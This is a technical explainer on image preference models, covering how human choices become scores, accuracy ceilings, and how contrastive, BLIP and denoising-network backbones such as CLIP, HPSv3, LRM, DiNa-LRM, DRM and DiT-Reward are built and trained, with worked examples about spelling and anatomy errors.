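# Reconstruction-trained and contrastive encoders as backbones for image preference models

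## What an image preference model is and which encoders it can use

An image preference model is a neural network that takes a text prompt and an image generated from it and returns a single score. Developers train it on human choices so that images people preferred score higher than images they rejected. It is also called a reward model, a term from reinforcement learning, because the score can serve as the reward when developers train an image generator further. Developers also use the score to pick the best of several candidate images and to rank generators.

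Most image preference models start from a pretrained network, called the backbone, because human choices are slow to collect. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) needed two months of annotation for 136,892 compared pairs. By comparison, CLIP, an OpenAI network that matches pictures with captions, learned from 400 million captioned pictures (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). A preference model computes its score from the backbone's features, the lists of numbers that the backbone produces from a picture. The early preference models (ImageReward, PickScore, HPS and its successor HPSv2) used backbones that had learned to match pictures with captions. Since 2025, several groups have instead used image generators, which learned to restore corrupted pictures. The choice of backbone matters because people judge pictures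 on attributes such as spelling, object counts and anatomy, and a score cannot respond to an attribute that the backbone fails to represent.

### From a human choice to a score

Suppose an image generator makes two pictures from the prompt "three children holding a sign that says OPEN". In picture A the children look right, but the sign reads OEPN. In picture B the sign is correct, but one child has six fingers on one hand. A person choosing between them must weigh spelling against anatomy. Anatomical errors were common in the pictures behind the early datasets. Annotators hired by Xu and colleagues flagged distorted, missing or duplicated body parts in about 21% of images. Those images came from early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and the rate for current generators is probably lower.

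Suppose a preference model gives picture A a score of 1.2 and picture B a score of 0.4. The Bradley-Terry rule, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

The difference is 0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.449, and 1/1.449 is about 0.69, so the model predicts that A wins about 69% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both scores does not change the prediction. A single score therefore has no fixed meaning, and scores from two different preference models are not on a common scale.

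The model is trained on pairs of pictures labelled with a person's choice. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the chosen picture. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the person chose A and 1.17 if they chose B. Choosing B pushes the two scores towards each other more strongly than choosing A pushes them apart. Xu and colleagues used this loss for ImageReward. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) wrote it for PickScore as a softmax over the two scores, which is algebraically equivalent, and set the target to half and half where a user had declared a tie. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, adopted an older alternative, the Thurstone model. It treats the quality a person perceives as the score plus random Gaussian noise, and calculates the probability from the normal curve instead of the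 logistic one. For a single pair, the two rules behave much alike.

This kind of label records which picture the person chose, but not why. If they chose A, the model learns only that A's total should be higher than B's. To learn whether the six fingers, the lighting or the children's faces decided the choice, it needs many pairs in which those attributes vary separately. If two attributes nearly always appear together in the training pictures, the model cannot learn from the labels which one affected people's choices.

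### Pairwise accuracy and its ceiling

The usual measure of a preference model is pairwise accuracy, the share of human-judged pairs in which the model scores the preferred image higher. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same definition to pairs held out from training. Random guessing gives 50%. Only the order of the two scores matters, so a margin of 0.01 counts the same as a margin of 3.

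Some papers score accuracy differently. Kirstain and colleagues let both users and models declare ties, and give half a point when only one of the two does. A random guesser scores 56.8% on their test set this way, so PickScore's 70.5% is only 13.7 points above chance.

No model can reach 100% on such labels, because people disagree. When Xu and colleagues had several people judge the same 778 pairs, two annotators agreed 65.3% of the time and two of the researchers 71.2%. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports 78.1% agreement between two individuals on its HPDv2 dataset. Agreement depended heavily on which generators had made the two pictures. It was 61.6% for two older systems of similar quality and 93.1% for Stable Diffusion 2.0 paired with the much weaker GLIDE. The maximum achievable accuracy is therefore higher on a benchmark full of unevenly matched pairs,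 where 80% can be a poorer result than 67% on a benchmark of closely matched ones.

A model can agree with people more often than two people agree with each other. If 80% of people prefer picture A to picture B, a model that always answers A matches a randomly drawn person 80% of the time. Two randomly drawn people match only when both say A or both say B, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Wu and colleagues explain that their model, HPSv2, reaches 83.3% on HPDv2 because it learns the average taste, while each individual departs from it. Claims that a preference model is "superhuman" usually refer only to this higher rate of agreement.

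Two other causes of the disagreement are missing context and stable differences in taste. In Pick-a-Pic, the person who wrote the prompt also made the choice. The outside judges, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, did not know what the writer had in mind, and they scored 68.0%. Pick-a-Pic also keeps a user identifier with each choice, which allowed *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) to fit personalized rewards for the 631 users with the most recorded pairs. If two users reliably disagree about a pair, a model that gives each picture a single score will mispredict one user's choice, however good its backbone is.

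Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of what a backbone misses, and tests of single attributes are better evidence. Suppose spelling decides 2% of the pairs in a test set. A model that cannot detect misspelling is still right on about half of them by chance, so it loses only about one percentage point of overall accuracy, which other differences between two models can easily hide.

### The encoder types

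An encoder is a network, or part of one, that turns an image into features. The information in those features depends on the task the encoder was originally trained to solve.

A **contrastive encoder** learns to place matching pictures and captions close together and mismatched ones apart. The standard example is CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder that each output a vector. Given a batch of N captioned pictures, training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. CLIP's batch size of 32,768 gives more than a billion false pairs per step. Radford and colleagues first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow, so they switched to the easier task of predicting which caption belongs to which picture. The features need to carry whatever distinguishes one caption from the rest. Captions seldom mention the number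 of fingers on a hand, but they sometimes quote a sign. Radford and colleagues report that CLIP learned some ability to read text in images, so a contrastive encoder may capture some information about spelling.

BLIP, the backbone of ImageReward, is often grouped with CLIP. Liu and colleagues, for instance, list ImageReward with PickScore and HPSv2 as "CLIP-based" reward models. The label fits ImageReward only loosely, because *BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains the network on three tasks at once. The first is contrastive, much like CLIP's. In the second, the text encoder attends directly to parts of the image and predicts whether the caption matches, and the training examples include mismatches chosen because they are hard to tell from real matches. In the third, the network generates the caption word by word, which is close to the task that CLIP's developers had given up. *From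 Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, credits the contrastive task with global alignment and the matching task with finer discrimination. ImageReward's results on a given attribute therefore do not necessarily carry over to PickScore or HPSv2, which do start from CLIP.

Vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that take images as well as text, have also become a common backbone, for example in HPSv3. They usually process the image with a vision encoder, often one with contrastive pretraining, and pass its output to a large language model.

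A **reconstruction-trained encoder** learns to restore a picture from a compressed, masked or noisy version of it. The autoencoder inside most current image generators, usually a variational autoencoder (VAE), restores pictures from a compressed version. Its encoder shrinks the picture's height and width by a fixed factor, and its decoder rebuilds the pixels from the result, as *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) describes. With a factor of eight, a picture of 512 × 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 × 64 cells, called the VAE latent, with several numbers in each cell. Training on pixel differences alone produces blur, so the training also uses a measure of perceptual similarity and a second network that penalizes unrealistic patches.

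A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by reconstructing hidden patches of an image. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) split each image into patches, hid about 75% of them, passed only the visible ones to the encoder, and used a small decoder to fill in the missing pixels. For a 224 × 224 pixel image split into 16 × 16 pixel patches, the encoder receives 49 of the 196 patches. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) attributes the high share of hidden patches to the similarity of neighbouring pixels, which would let a network fill small gaps by copying. The loss covers only the hidden patches, so the network gains nothing from reproducing the visible ones (*Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision*, 2025).

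The third member of the family, the denoising network, matters most for preference models. It is the core of a diffusion or flow-matching image generator. Training mixes the VAE latent z of a real picture with random noise ε, in the flow-matching version as (1 − t)z + tε, where t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the mixture and t, and predicts either the noise or the difference between noise and picture. To generate a picture, the generator starts with pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. A preference model built on this network skips generation. It passes a finished picture with added noise, often very little, through the network and takes the features from the intermediate layers.

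A text-to-image denoising network also takes a prompt as input, so it is not a pure reconstruction model. It is trained to restore a picture given a description of it, which favors features that connect words with parts of the picture. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds a preference model from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which also draws on contrastive training because two of its three text encoders, CLIP-L and OpenCLIP bigG, are the text halves of contrastive models. If such a preference model beats one built on CLIP, the reason may be the restoration task, the training on captions, or simply a larger network. An MAE or a VAE receives no text and would give a cleaner test of reconstruction, but neither can be used on its own to check whether a picture matches its prompt.

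A **self-distilled encoder**, such as Meta's DINOv2, is a third type. In distillation, one network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Li and colleagues define self-distillation as the case where the two networks are the same size. In DINOv2, the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student. The two receive different crops of the same picture, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. This training uses no captions and reconstructs no pixels, which makes such encoders useful for comparison. If DINOv2 represents an attribute well, neither caption matching nor pixel reconstruction can be necessary for representing it.

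### Four ways an attribute can fail to count

A preference model might give the same score to a picture with an OPEN sign and a copy with the sign misspelled as OEPN. This has four possible explanations, including that the backbone cannot represent spelling.

Resizing an image can make small text illegible before the backbone processes it. HPSv2 takes images at 224 × 224 pixels and divides them into patches of 14 × 14. If the original image is 1,024 pixels wide and its letters are 20 pixels tall, resizing shrinks them to a little over 4 pixels, and the whole word fits into roughly one patch. No training objective can recover the spelling from that. A VAE also compresses the image, but one can decode the latent to check whether the text is still legible.

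The letters may also reach the backbone intact but the attribute be absent from the features, because the backbone turns OPEN and OEPN into nearly identical numbers. The standard check is a frozen probe, a small predictor trained on the features while the backbone's weights stay fixed. If the probe can distinguish correct signs from misspelt ones, the features contain the information. A failed probe is weaker evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form too complex for a small predictor to extract.

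The score may also not depend on an attribute that the features contain, because the part of the preference model that computes the score was built or trained in a way that gives the relevant features no weight. DiT-Reward computes its score only from the features at picture positions and doesn't use the features that the network computes for the words of the prompt. Yang and colleagues suggest adding the prompt features to make the score more sensitive to the prompt.

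Finally, the human annotators may not have rewarded the attribute. Wu and colleagues told their annotators to judge beauty and fidelity first and to consider the prompt mainly when two pictures are otherwise close. In their example, the prompt asks for a cat with two horns, and a well-made cat with elf ears instead of horns ranks above a badly distorted one. The guidelines for ImageReward also place fidelity above prompt match in most cases. They make an exception when a picture matches the text clearly better and is only slightly less faithful to reality, but not when the picture has errors in a person's body. Under those rules, picture A, with OEPN on the sign and the right number of fingers, should beat picture B. A model trained on such labels could represent both defects perfectly and still match its labels by scoring the misspelled picture higher.

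Encoding has failed only when information is lost in resizing or compression, or when the features don't contain the attribute. A different backbone may fix either problem, but it won't fix labels that don't penalize misspelling. If the features already contain the attribute, a better scoring head or better training pairs may be an easier fix.

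## How the scorers are built on CLIP, BLIP and denoising networks

Picture A, in which the children look right but the sign reads OEPN, might measure 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, with letters 20 pixels tall. Preference models, or scorers, differ in how much they shrink the picture first, where the prompt enters the computation, and how much of the picture's layout is left when the last layers produce the score. These choices affect whether the misspelling can change the result, separately from what the backbone learned in pretraining.

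### PickScore, HPSv2 and MPS

PickScore and HPSv2 keep the structure of CLIP and change only its weights. HPSv2 shrinks picture A to 224 × 224 pixels and divides it into 256 patches, which the image encoder condenses into one vector. The text encoder separately produces a vector of the same length from the prompt. The model scales both vectors to length 1 and computes

s = τ (v · u)

where v is the picture vector, u is the prompt vector and τ is a scale factor. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so it cannot exceed 1. The scale factor turns small differences between cosines into usable differences between scores. Suppose τ is 100 and pictures A and B have cosines of 0.22 and 0.21. Their scores are then 22 and 21, and the Bradley-Terry rule gives A about a 73% chance of winning.

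The image encoder never receives the prompt, so it produces the same vector for picture A whether the prompt mentions a sign or only the children. That vector has to hold every detail that any prompt might mention, including the order of four small letters.

Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned PickScore on the first version of Pick-a-Pic, in which users of a web application made about 584,000 choices, including ties, between pictures from four generators. Wu and colleagues point out that the 4.7% of distinct prompts that occur more than 50 times account for 34.9% of the entries. The prompts are therefore less varied than the number of choices suggests.

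For HPSv2, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 645,090 comparisons from their dataset, HPDv2. These come from 107,515 groups of four pictures, each ranked by one annotator. Each ranking yields six pairs, which are not independent because they all reflect one person's view of one prompt. The training pictures come from four generators and from COCO Captions, a collection of captioned photographs.

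The prompts also differ from those in Pick-a-Pic. Many came from DiffusionDB, a database of prompts that users typed into Stable Diffusion. About 15% of its prompts name the artist Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% contain "artstation", the name of a website for artists. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite such prompts as single plain sentences, partly because contradictory style words made it hard for annotators to judge whether a picture matched its prompt.

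HPSv2's loss is nearly the same as PickScore's, except that its training pairs have no ties. When the two models score a picture differently, the cause is therefore more likely to be the training data than the architecture.

MPS also starts from CLIP. Liu and colleagues describe it as extending the single-score approach to several dimensions of preference. This partly addresses the problem that an overall choice doesn't show why someone preferred an image. But MPS keeps the same backbone, so if CLIP's image encoder loses a detail, the score for every dimension is computed without it.

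### ImageReward and HPSv3

ImageReward combines the prompt with the picture before it condenses the picture into one vector. BLIP's image encoder, a large vision transformer, produces features for each patch. The 12-layer text encoder then applies cross-attention: for each word of the prompt, it computes a weight for every patch and adds the weighted average of the patch features to the features of the word. The word OPEN can thus draw mainly on the patches that show the sign. A small multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers, turns the combined features h into the score:

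s = MLP(h(prompt, picture))

The misspelling can affect ImageReward's score only if the patch features still distinguish OEPN from OPEN. If they do, the letters can affect that score more directly than they can affect PickScore's or HPSv2's.

Xu and colleagues chose BLIP after it predicted preferences better than a CLIP model with a similar MLP added. They suggest that BLIP's cleaner training captions may be part of the reason, and note that its text encoder processes the picture together with the words. Their comparison does not separate these two explanations.

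ImageReward overfitted quickly during training, so Xu and colleagues tried freezing different shares of the transformer layers and got the best results with 70% frozen. Most of the model is therefore unchanged BLIP, which limited how much fine-tuning could add to what BLIP already represented. The training set contains about 130,000 compared pairs. Annotators ranked four to nine images per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt when there are no ties.

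HPSv3 is the main baseline for the newer denoising models. Its larger version starts from Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model with about 7 billion parameters that accepts images at varying resolutions, and its smaller version has 2 billion. The language model processes image features and the prompt together, so the two interact through many layers. According to Liu and colleagues, the usual way to get a score from such a model is to replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number, and to train the model with a Bradley-Terry or squared-error loss.

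The HPSv3 training mixture starts with HPDv3, a newer preference dataset that includes images from more recent generators. According to Yang and colleagues, who reused the mixture for DiT-Reward, it also includes a filtered part of HPDv2, samples from Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward, and choices by Midjourney users.

### LRM

The scorers built on denoising networks take the VAE latent as input. For a 512 × 512 pixel image, the VAE of Stable Diffusion 3.5 stores 16 numbers in each cell of a 64 × 64 grid, so 65,536 numbers replace 786,432 colour values.

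The noise that these models add to the latent complicates training because people judged the finished pictures, not the noisy versions. Suppose a person preferred picture B only because its sign was spelled correctly. With enough noise, the letters become unreadable in both pictures, but B is still labeled the winner. The network can then fit the label only by using something else, such as the lighting or composition. The four denoising models differ largely in how their developers dealt with this problem.

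*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) introduced the Latent Reward Model (LRM), the earliest of the four. LRM was designed to score half-finished pictures during generation, but it can also score finished ones. One version uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the other uses SDXL, a larger successor. Both generators have a denoising network called a U-Net. Its "down" blocks process the latent at progressively coarser resolutions, then a middle block processes the result before the network restores the original resolution. LRM takes the features from the down blocks and the middle block and averages each set over all positions in the picture.

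The developers found that these averages were too weakly related to the prompt. They therefore run the network a second time with an empty prompt and calculate

V_enh = V_mid + (g − 1)(V_mid − V_empty)

where V_mid and V_empty are the middle-block features with and without the prompt. The difference between them is the part of the features that depends on the prompt, and g sets how strongly to amplify it. With the chosen value of 7.5, a feature that equals 0.6 with the prompt and 0.5 without it becomes 0.6 + 6.5 × 0.1 = 1.25. The idea comes from classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that makes image generators follow their prompts more closely.

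LRM then joins the enhanced features to those of the down blocks and projects them to a single picture vector v. The score is again τ(v · u), with both vectors scaled to length 1 and τ starting at about 14.3, as in CLIP. Only v is computed differently. The prompt vector u still comes from the generator's text encoder, which for the SDXL version is OpenCLIP ViT-bigG, the text half of a contrastive model. The denoising network therefore learns to produce vectors that match those of a contrastive text encoder.

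The developers draw a noise level at random, add noise at that level to both images, and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the two scores. They train the U-Net and the text encoder and keep the VAE frozen.

LRM's developers removed most of the training pairs to reduce the number of labels that no longer fit the noisy pictures. They reasoned a picture that is better in every respect will probably still look better under noise, whereas one that wins on detail but matches the prompt less well may not. Pick-a-Pic has many pairs of the second kind. Nearly half of the winning pictures scored lower than the losing ones on an automatic aesthetic predictor, and around 40% had a lower CLIP score. The developers kept a pair only if the winner did at least as well as the loser on CLIP score and on VQAScore, another automatic measure of prompt match, and was at most 0.5 points worse on the aesthetic predictor.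 This left 168,539 of 511,840 pairs.

This filter discards every pair in which people overruled CLIP, which are the pairs that would teach a model to correct CLIP's mistakes. For example, if CLIP misreads a sign and people do not, the filter will probably remove the pair. A failure that LRM shares with PickScore could therefore come from the training data rather than from LRM's U-Net backbone.

In the developers' tests, the choice of training pairs strongly affected which attributes LRM's score followed. They trained LRM on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with three versions of the filter and correlated its score differences with those of other measures. With the strictest filter, which allowed no aesthetic disadvantage, the correlation was 0.49 with the aesthetic predictor and 0.10 with CLIP. With the loosest, which allowed a disadvantage of one point, it was −0.12 with the aesthetic predictor and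 0.45 with CLIP. The backbone was the same, so the difference came from the training pairs alone. Amplifying the prompt had a much smaller effect, raising the correlation with CLIP from 0.32 to 0.36.

### DiNa-LRM

DiNa-LRM, which Liu and colleagues published in February 2026, keeps the noisy training pairs but makes the loss less demanding as noise increases. Its backbone is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a transformer that processes image and text tokens together. Liu and colleagues use 12 of its blocks and take image and text features from layers 4, 8 and 12. They adjust these features according to the noise level and combine them across layers.

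A query-based head then produces the score. Each of its four learned query vectors takes a weighted average of the picture and text tokens. In a second step, the queries use only the picture tokens. The head averages the four results and passes the average through an MLP. A query could in principle put most of its weight on the few tokens that show a sign or a hand.

The loss rests on the Thurstone model, and Liu and colleagues let the variance of its random term grow with the noise level t of the latent:

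σ²(t) = 2t² + 0.01

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((s_A − s_B) / √(2σ²(t)))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Take a score difference of 0.5. On a clean latent (t = 0), the denominator is 0.14 and the predicted probability is above 99.9%. At t = 0.4 the denominator is 0.81 and the probability falls to 73%, and at t = 0.8 it is 62%. The same score difference thus counts as weaker evidence when the picture is harder to make out, and a wrong prediction there has less influence on training.

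The model minimizes the fidelity loss, 1 − √P, instead of the negative logarithm of P, where P is the probability it gives to the picture that the person chose. If P is 0.01, the logarithmic loss is 4.6, but the fidelity loss is 0.9 and can never exceed 1. This limits the effect of pairs that the model gets badly wrong, which probably include many mislabelled ones.

Liu and colleagues train the model for one pass over a subset of HPDv3 with about 800,000 comparisons. Over 80% of the pictures keep their original size and proportions. For each pair, they draw t uniformly between 0 and 1 and add the same noise to both pictures. They train the backbone with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices.

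To score a finished picture, DiNa-LRM normally adds noise at t = 0.4, so the input is 60% latent and 40% noise. It can also run the backbone at t = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and pass the features from all three runs to the head, which computes a single score. Liu and colleagues chose these settings because accuracy was highest at intermediate noise levels. But small letters are among the first things that noise obscures, so settings that are best on average may be poor for judging spelling.

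Because the added noise is random, a picture's score changes slightly each time it is computed, whereas PickScore and ImageReward give the same score every time. Liu and colleagues scored 1,000 pairs ten times each. On average, 2.3% of a pair's verdicts went against its majority verdict at t = 0.4, and 6.3% did at t = 0.8. The typical score difference within a pair also grew with the noise level, from 0.27 at t = 0.01 to 1.41 at t = 0.8, so scores computed at different noise levels are not comparable.

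### DRM and DiT-Reward

The Diffusion-based Reward Model, or DRM (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, May 2026), starts from the same generator as DiNa-LRM, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but makes almost no allowance for noise in the loss. Like LRM, it scores intermediate stages of generation as well as finished pictures. The developers removed the generator's last three transformer layers to bring the model close in size to the 2-billion-parameter version of HPSv3, and fine-tuned all the remaining layers.

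DRM's head preserves the layout of the picture for longer than LRM's. A linear layer first shortens the features of each picture token. The head then arranges them as a two-dimensional map, in which each token covers a block of 2 × 2 latent cells, and applies a small convolutional network. Convolutions combine neighbouring positions, so the head can respond to local patterns before it pools the map and computes the score:

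s = MLP(Pool(Conv(map)))

The model is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on two latents noised to a random level. The loss has no term for the greater uncertainty at high noise, so the model has to be as confident about a nearly unrecognizable pair as about a clean one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training for every stage of generation may somewhat reduce accuracy on finished pictures.

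DRM's training set has 1.4 million pairs from HPDv3, Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward, all resized to 512 × 512 pixels. At that size, the letters in picture A are 10 pixels tall, a little more than one latent cell. In DiNa-LRM, which keeps most pictures at their original size, they would be two and a half cells tall. HPSv2 shrinks them to about a third of the height of one patch. When Zhang and colleagues trained DRM with the same backbone at 256 × 256 pixels, it was less accurate on all four of their benchmarks. Any advantage a denoising model has over HPSv2 might therefore partly reflect its higher input resolution.

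DiT-Reward, from June 2026, avoids most of the noise problem by adding very little noise. Its input is 0.995 times the latent plus 0.005 times random noise. Yang and colleagues add some noise because the network never learned to process perfectly clean latents, but they keep the amount small so that the model scores the actual picture rather than a degraded version.

The backbone is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with about 8 billion parameters and 38 layers. DiT-Reward takes the features of the picture tokens from layers 15, 23, 28 and 37, counting from zero. For each layer, it averages the features over all positions, which gives a vector of 2,432 numbers. It joins the four vectors into one of 9,728 numbers and passes that to an MLP:

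s = MLP([f₁₅, f₂₃, f₂₈, f₃₇])

Yang and colleagues trained DiT-Reward's backbone and head with the plain Bradley-Terry loss and kept the VAE and text encoders frozen. They made two to three passes over the HPSv3 mixture and added no other data, so DiT-Reward and HPSv3 have different backbones and heads but share the same source of labels.

Averaging over all positions could make local defects hard to detect. At 512 × 512 pixels, picture A has 1,024 tokens, and the word on the sign covers fewer than ten of them. If only those tokens differed between OPEN and OEPN, they would make up less than 1% of each average. The problem may be smaller in practice, because attention in the earlier layers can pass information about the sign to other positions, and fine-tuning can strengthen that effect. When Liu and colleagues replaced DiNa-LRM's queries with simple averaging, average accuracy fell by less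 than half a percentage point. This suggests that averaging does little harm to predictions of overall preference, but it is weak evidence about spelling or fingers, which decide few of the pairs.

### Shared parts and mismatched training data

The denoising models also rely on contrastive training, since two of the three text encoders in Stable Diffusion 3.5 come from CLIP models. The third is T5-XXL, a language model trained on text alone. According to Yang and colleagues, the Large version joins the word features from the two CLIP encoders to those from T5 and feeds them to the transformer as text tokens. The CLIP encoders alone also supply a vector summarizing the prompt, which enters with the noise level and conditions the whole network.

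The denoising models have no CLIP image encoder. Their image features come from the VAE and the denoising network, while part of their information about the prompt comes from CLIP's text encoder. If a denoising model fails to detect that a picture contains two children instead of three, the error could come from its image features or from its representation of the word "three". A test that changes the picture and keeps the prompt fixed gives better evidence about the image features.

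The following table sets out the main differences in design and training data.

| Preference model | Backbone | From features to score | Training comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | CLIP | Scaled dot product | About 584,000, including ties (Pick-a-Pic) |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | Scaled dot product | 645,090 (HPDv2) |
| ImageReward | BLIP | Cross-attention, MLP | About 130,000 (own dataset) |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | Output head on a language model | HPDv3 and four other sources |
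| LRM | Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL | Averaged features, scaled dot product | 168,539 (filtered Pick-a-Pic) |
| DiNa-LRM | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Four queries, MLP | About 800,000 (HPDv3) |
| DRM | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, shortened | Convolutions, pooling, MLP | 1.4 million (HPDv3, Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward) |
| DiT-Reward | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Averages from four layers, MLP | Same mixture as HPSv3 |

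Most pairs of models in the table differ in backbone, head and data. PickScore and LRM both use Pick-a-Pic, but LRM uses only a third of the decided pairs. DRM and HPSv3 have similar data and, in their smaller versions, similar size. The closest match is DiT-Reward and HPSv3, which share a training mixture but differ in size. DiT-Reward's denoising backbone has about 8 billion parameters, with roughly 5 billion more in the frozen text encoders, compared with about 7 billion for HPSv3.

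### The cost of scoring latents and pixels

When developers train a generator against a preference model such as HPSv3, the VAE has to decode the generator's latents into pixels before the model can score them. A preference model built on a denoising network can skip this step if it works on the same latents, which gave developers a practical reason to build one.

Yang and colleagues measured the difference on 512 × 512 pictures, one at a time, on a single workstation graphics card. DiT-Reward took 54 milliseconds per picture when it received latents, while HPSv3 took 89. Both needed about 16 GB of memory. But when DiT-Reward received pixels, it took 154 milliseconds and needed 27.2 GB. It is therefore faster than HPSv3 only inside a training loop with a compatible generator. It takes about 1.7 times as long as HPSv3 to score picture files or the output of a generator with a different VAE.

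The savings can be larger when the training method needs gradients. Reward feedback learning (ReFL), which Xu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward, adjusts the generator by calculating how a small change in its output would change the score. With a pixel-based model, this calculation must also run back through the VAE decoder. Liu and colleagues compared DiNa-LRM with HPSv3 for one ReFL training step at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. DiNa-LRM reduced peak memory by 51.4% and the computation for the score itself by 71.1%. Some of this reduction must come from its smaller backbone, since it uses part of a generator with about 2 billion parameters, while HPSv3 has 7 billion.

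A preference model that makes these savings depends on the VAE it was trained with, because another VAE can encode the same picture as a quite different grid of numbers, which the model cannot use. The LRM built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 worked as a training signal for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger text encoder but the same VAE. When it was used to train SDXL, which has a different VAE, SDXL's score on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, fell from 49.4 to 40.9. Liu and colleagues likewise used a DiNa-LRM built on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to train the Large version, which shares its latent space, and they do not claim that it would transfer to generators with other VAEs.

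Developers can get around the restriction by decoding a picture into pixels with one VAE and re-encoding it with the other. A denoising model also uses this method to score the pictures in a preference benchmark, which come from many generators. The extra steps remove the speed advantage, and the re-encoding may lose some fine detail.

A latent-based model also never receives the decoded image that people see. Liu and colleagues warn that it may underweight defects that are visible in the pixels but not in the latent, and that training a generator against it could amplify those defects. They suggest adding a light check on the pixels, which would reduce the savings. For small text, the risk depends on how reliably the decoder turns a latent into legible letters.

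## What each training objective keeps and discards in theory

A training objective favors the details that lower its loss. Recording a detail does not help a contrastive encoder if captions never mention it, and barely helps an autoencoder if it accounts for very little of the variation between pictures. Researchers have derived both effects for simplified models, most of them linear. The results lead to predictions about spelling and hands that experiments on real backbones can test.

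### The optimum of the contrastive loss

CLIP minimizes the symmetric InfoNCE loss. For a batch of N pictures x₁, …, x_N with captions y₁, …, y_N and a similarity g(x, y), the loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp g(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σₖ exp g(xᵢ, yₖ) ) + log( exp g(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σₖ exp g(xₖ, yᵢ) ) ]

In CLIP, g is the scaled dot product τ(v · u), which PickScore and HPSv2 keep. The first logarithm is high when a picture is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions, and the second is high when a caption is more similar to its own picture than to the other pictures.

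Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, restate a known result about this loss. For very large batches, it is lowest when

g(x, y) = log( p(y | x) / p(y) ) + constant

The logarithm of p(y | x)/p(y) is called the pointwise mutual information, which compares how likely caption y is for picture x with how likely it is for pictures in general. By Bayes's rule, if one caption in the batch belongs to the picture and the rest are random, the probability that caption k is the right one is proportional to p(yₖ | x)/p(yₖ). The softmax in the loss reproduces that probability when exp g is proportional to the same ratio. The factor of proportionality could differ from picture to picture, but the second half of the loss rules that out.

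Suppose two pictures of a waving child are identical except that the waving hand has six fingers in one of them. If people would caption both pictures in the same way, the caption distribution p(y | x) is the same for both, and so is the ideal similarity to every caption. A perfectly trained CLIP could then give both pictures the same score for any prompt.

Spelling is different because captions sometimes quote signs. Suppose a caption containing the word OPEN has a probability of 0.02 for a picture of a correctly spelled sign and 0.01 for a picture of a sign misspelled as OEPN, since some people would write the intended word. The ideal similarities then differ by log 2, or about 0.69. With a scale factor of 100, the two cosines need to differ by only 0.007. The loss rewards recording the spelling, but the reward depends on how often and how faithfully captions quote text.

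The optimum is also defined only for pictures in the training data. CLIP's training pictures predate the current image generators and probably include few six-fingered hands, so the loss barely constrains how the encoder represents such pictures.

Uesaka and colleagues also prove that if the similarity reaches its optimum, a linear classifier on the image features comes close to the best possible classifier. This requires that each label correspond to a group of captions, such as "a photo of a dog" and "an example of a dog", and that the captions in a group carry little information about the picture beyond the label. If the similarity is off by at most Δ everywhere, the classifier's loss rises by at most 2Δ. The guarantee does not extend to a label such as "has six fingers" if captions do not express it.

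### What can survive outside the text comparison

A real CLIP model cannot reach this optimum exactly. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a review of multimodal learning, cites a proof that dot products of d-dimensional features cannot reproduce the ideal similarities when the matrix of those similarities has rank above d + 1. The encoder can then only approximate them, and distinctions that captions rarely make are probably among the first it represents poorly.

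*A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) argues that useful features need not capture pointwise mutual information. For pairs that never occur together, the ideal value is minus infinity, which a bounded similarity cannot reach. Closer approximations of mutual information also do not appear to give better features. The optimum therefore indicates what the loss rewards but does not describe what a trained CLIP model contains.

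The features can also contain information that the contrastive loss doesn't reward. Suppose one component of the image vector measures how malformed a hand is, and every caption vector has a zero in that position. The component then adds nothing to the dot product, though it has a small indirect effect because CLIP scales the vectors to length 1. Fine-tuning on preferences could make that component negative in every prompt vector, so that malformed hands lower the score. PickScore and HPSv2 could learn to penalize a defect in this way even though pretraining never used that information.

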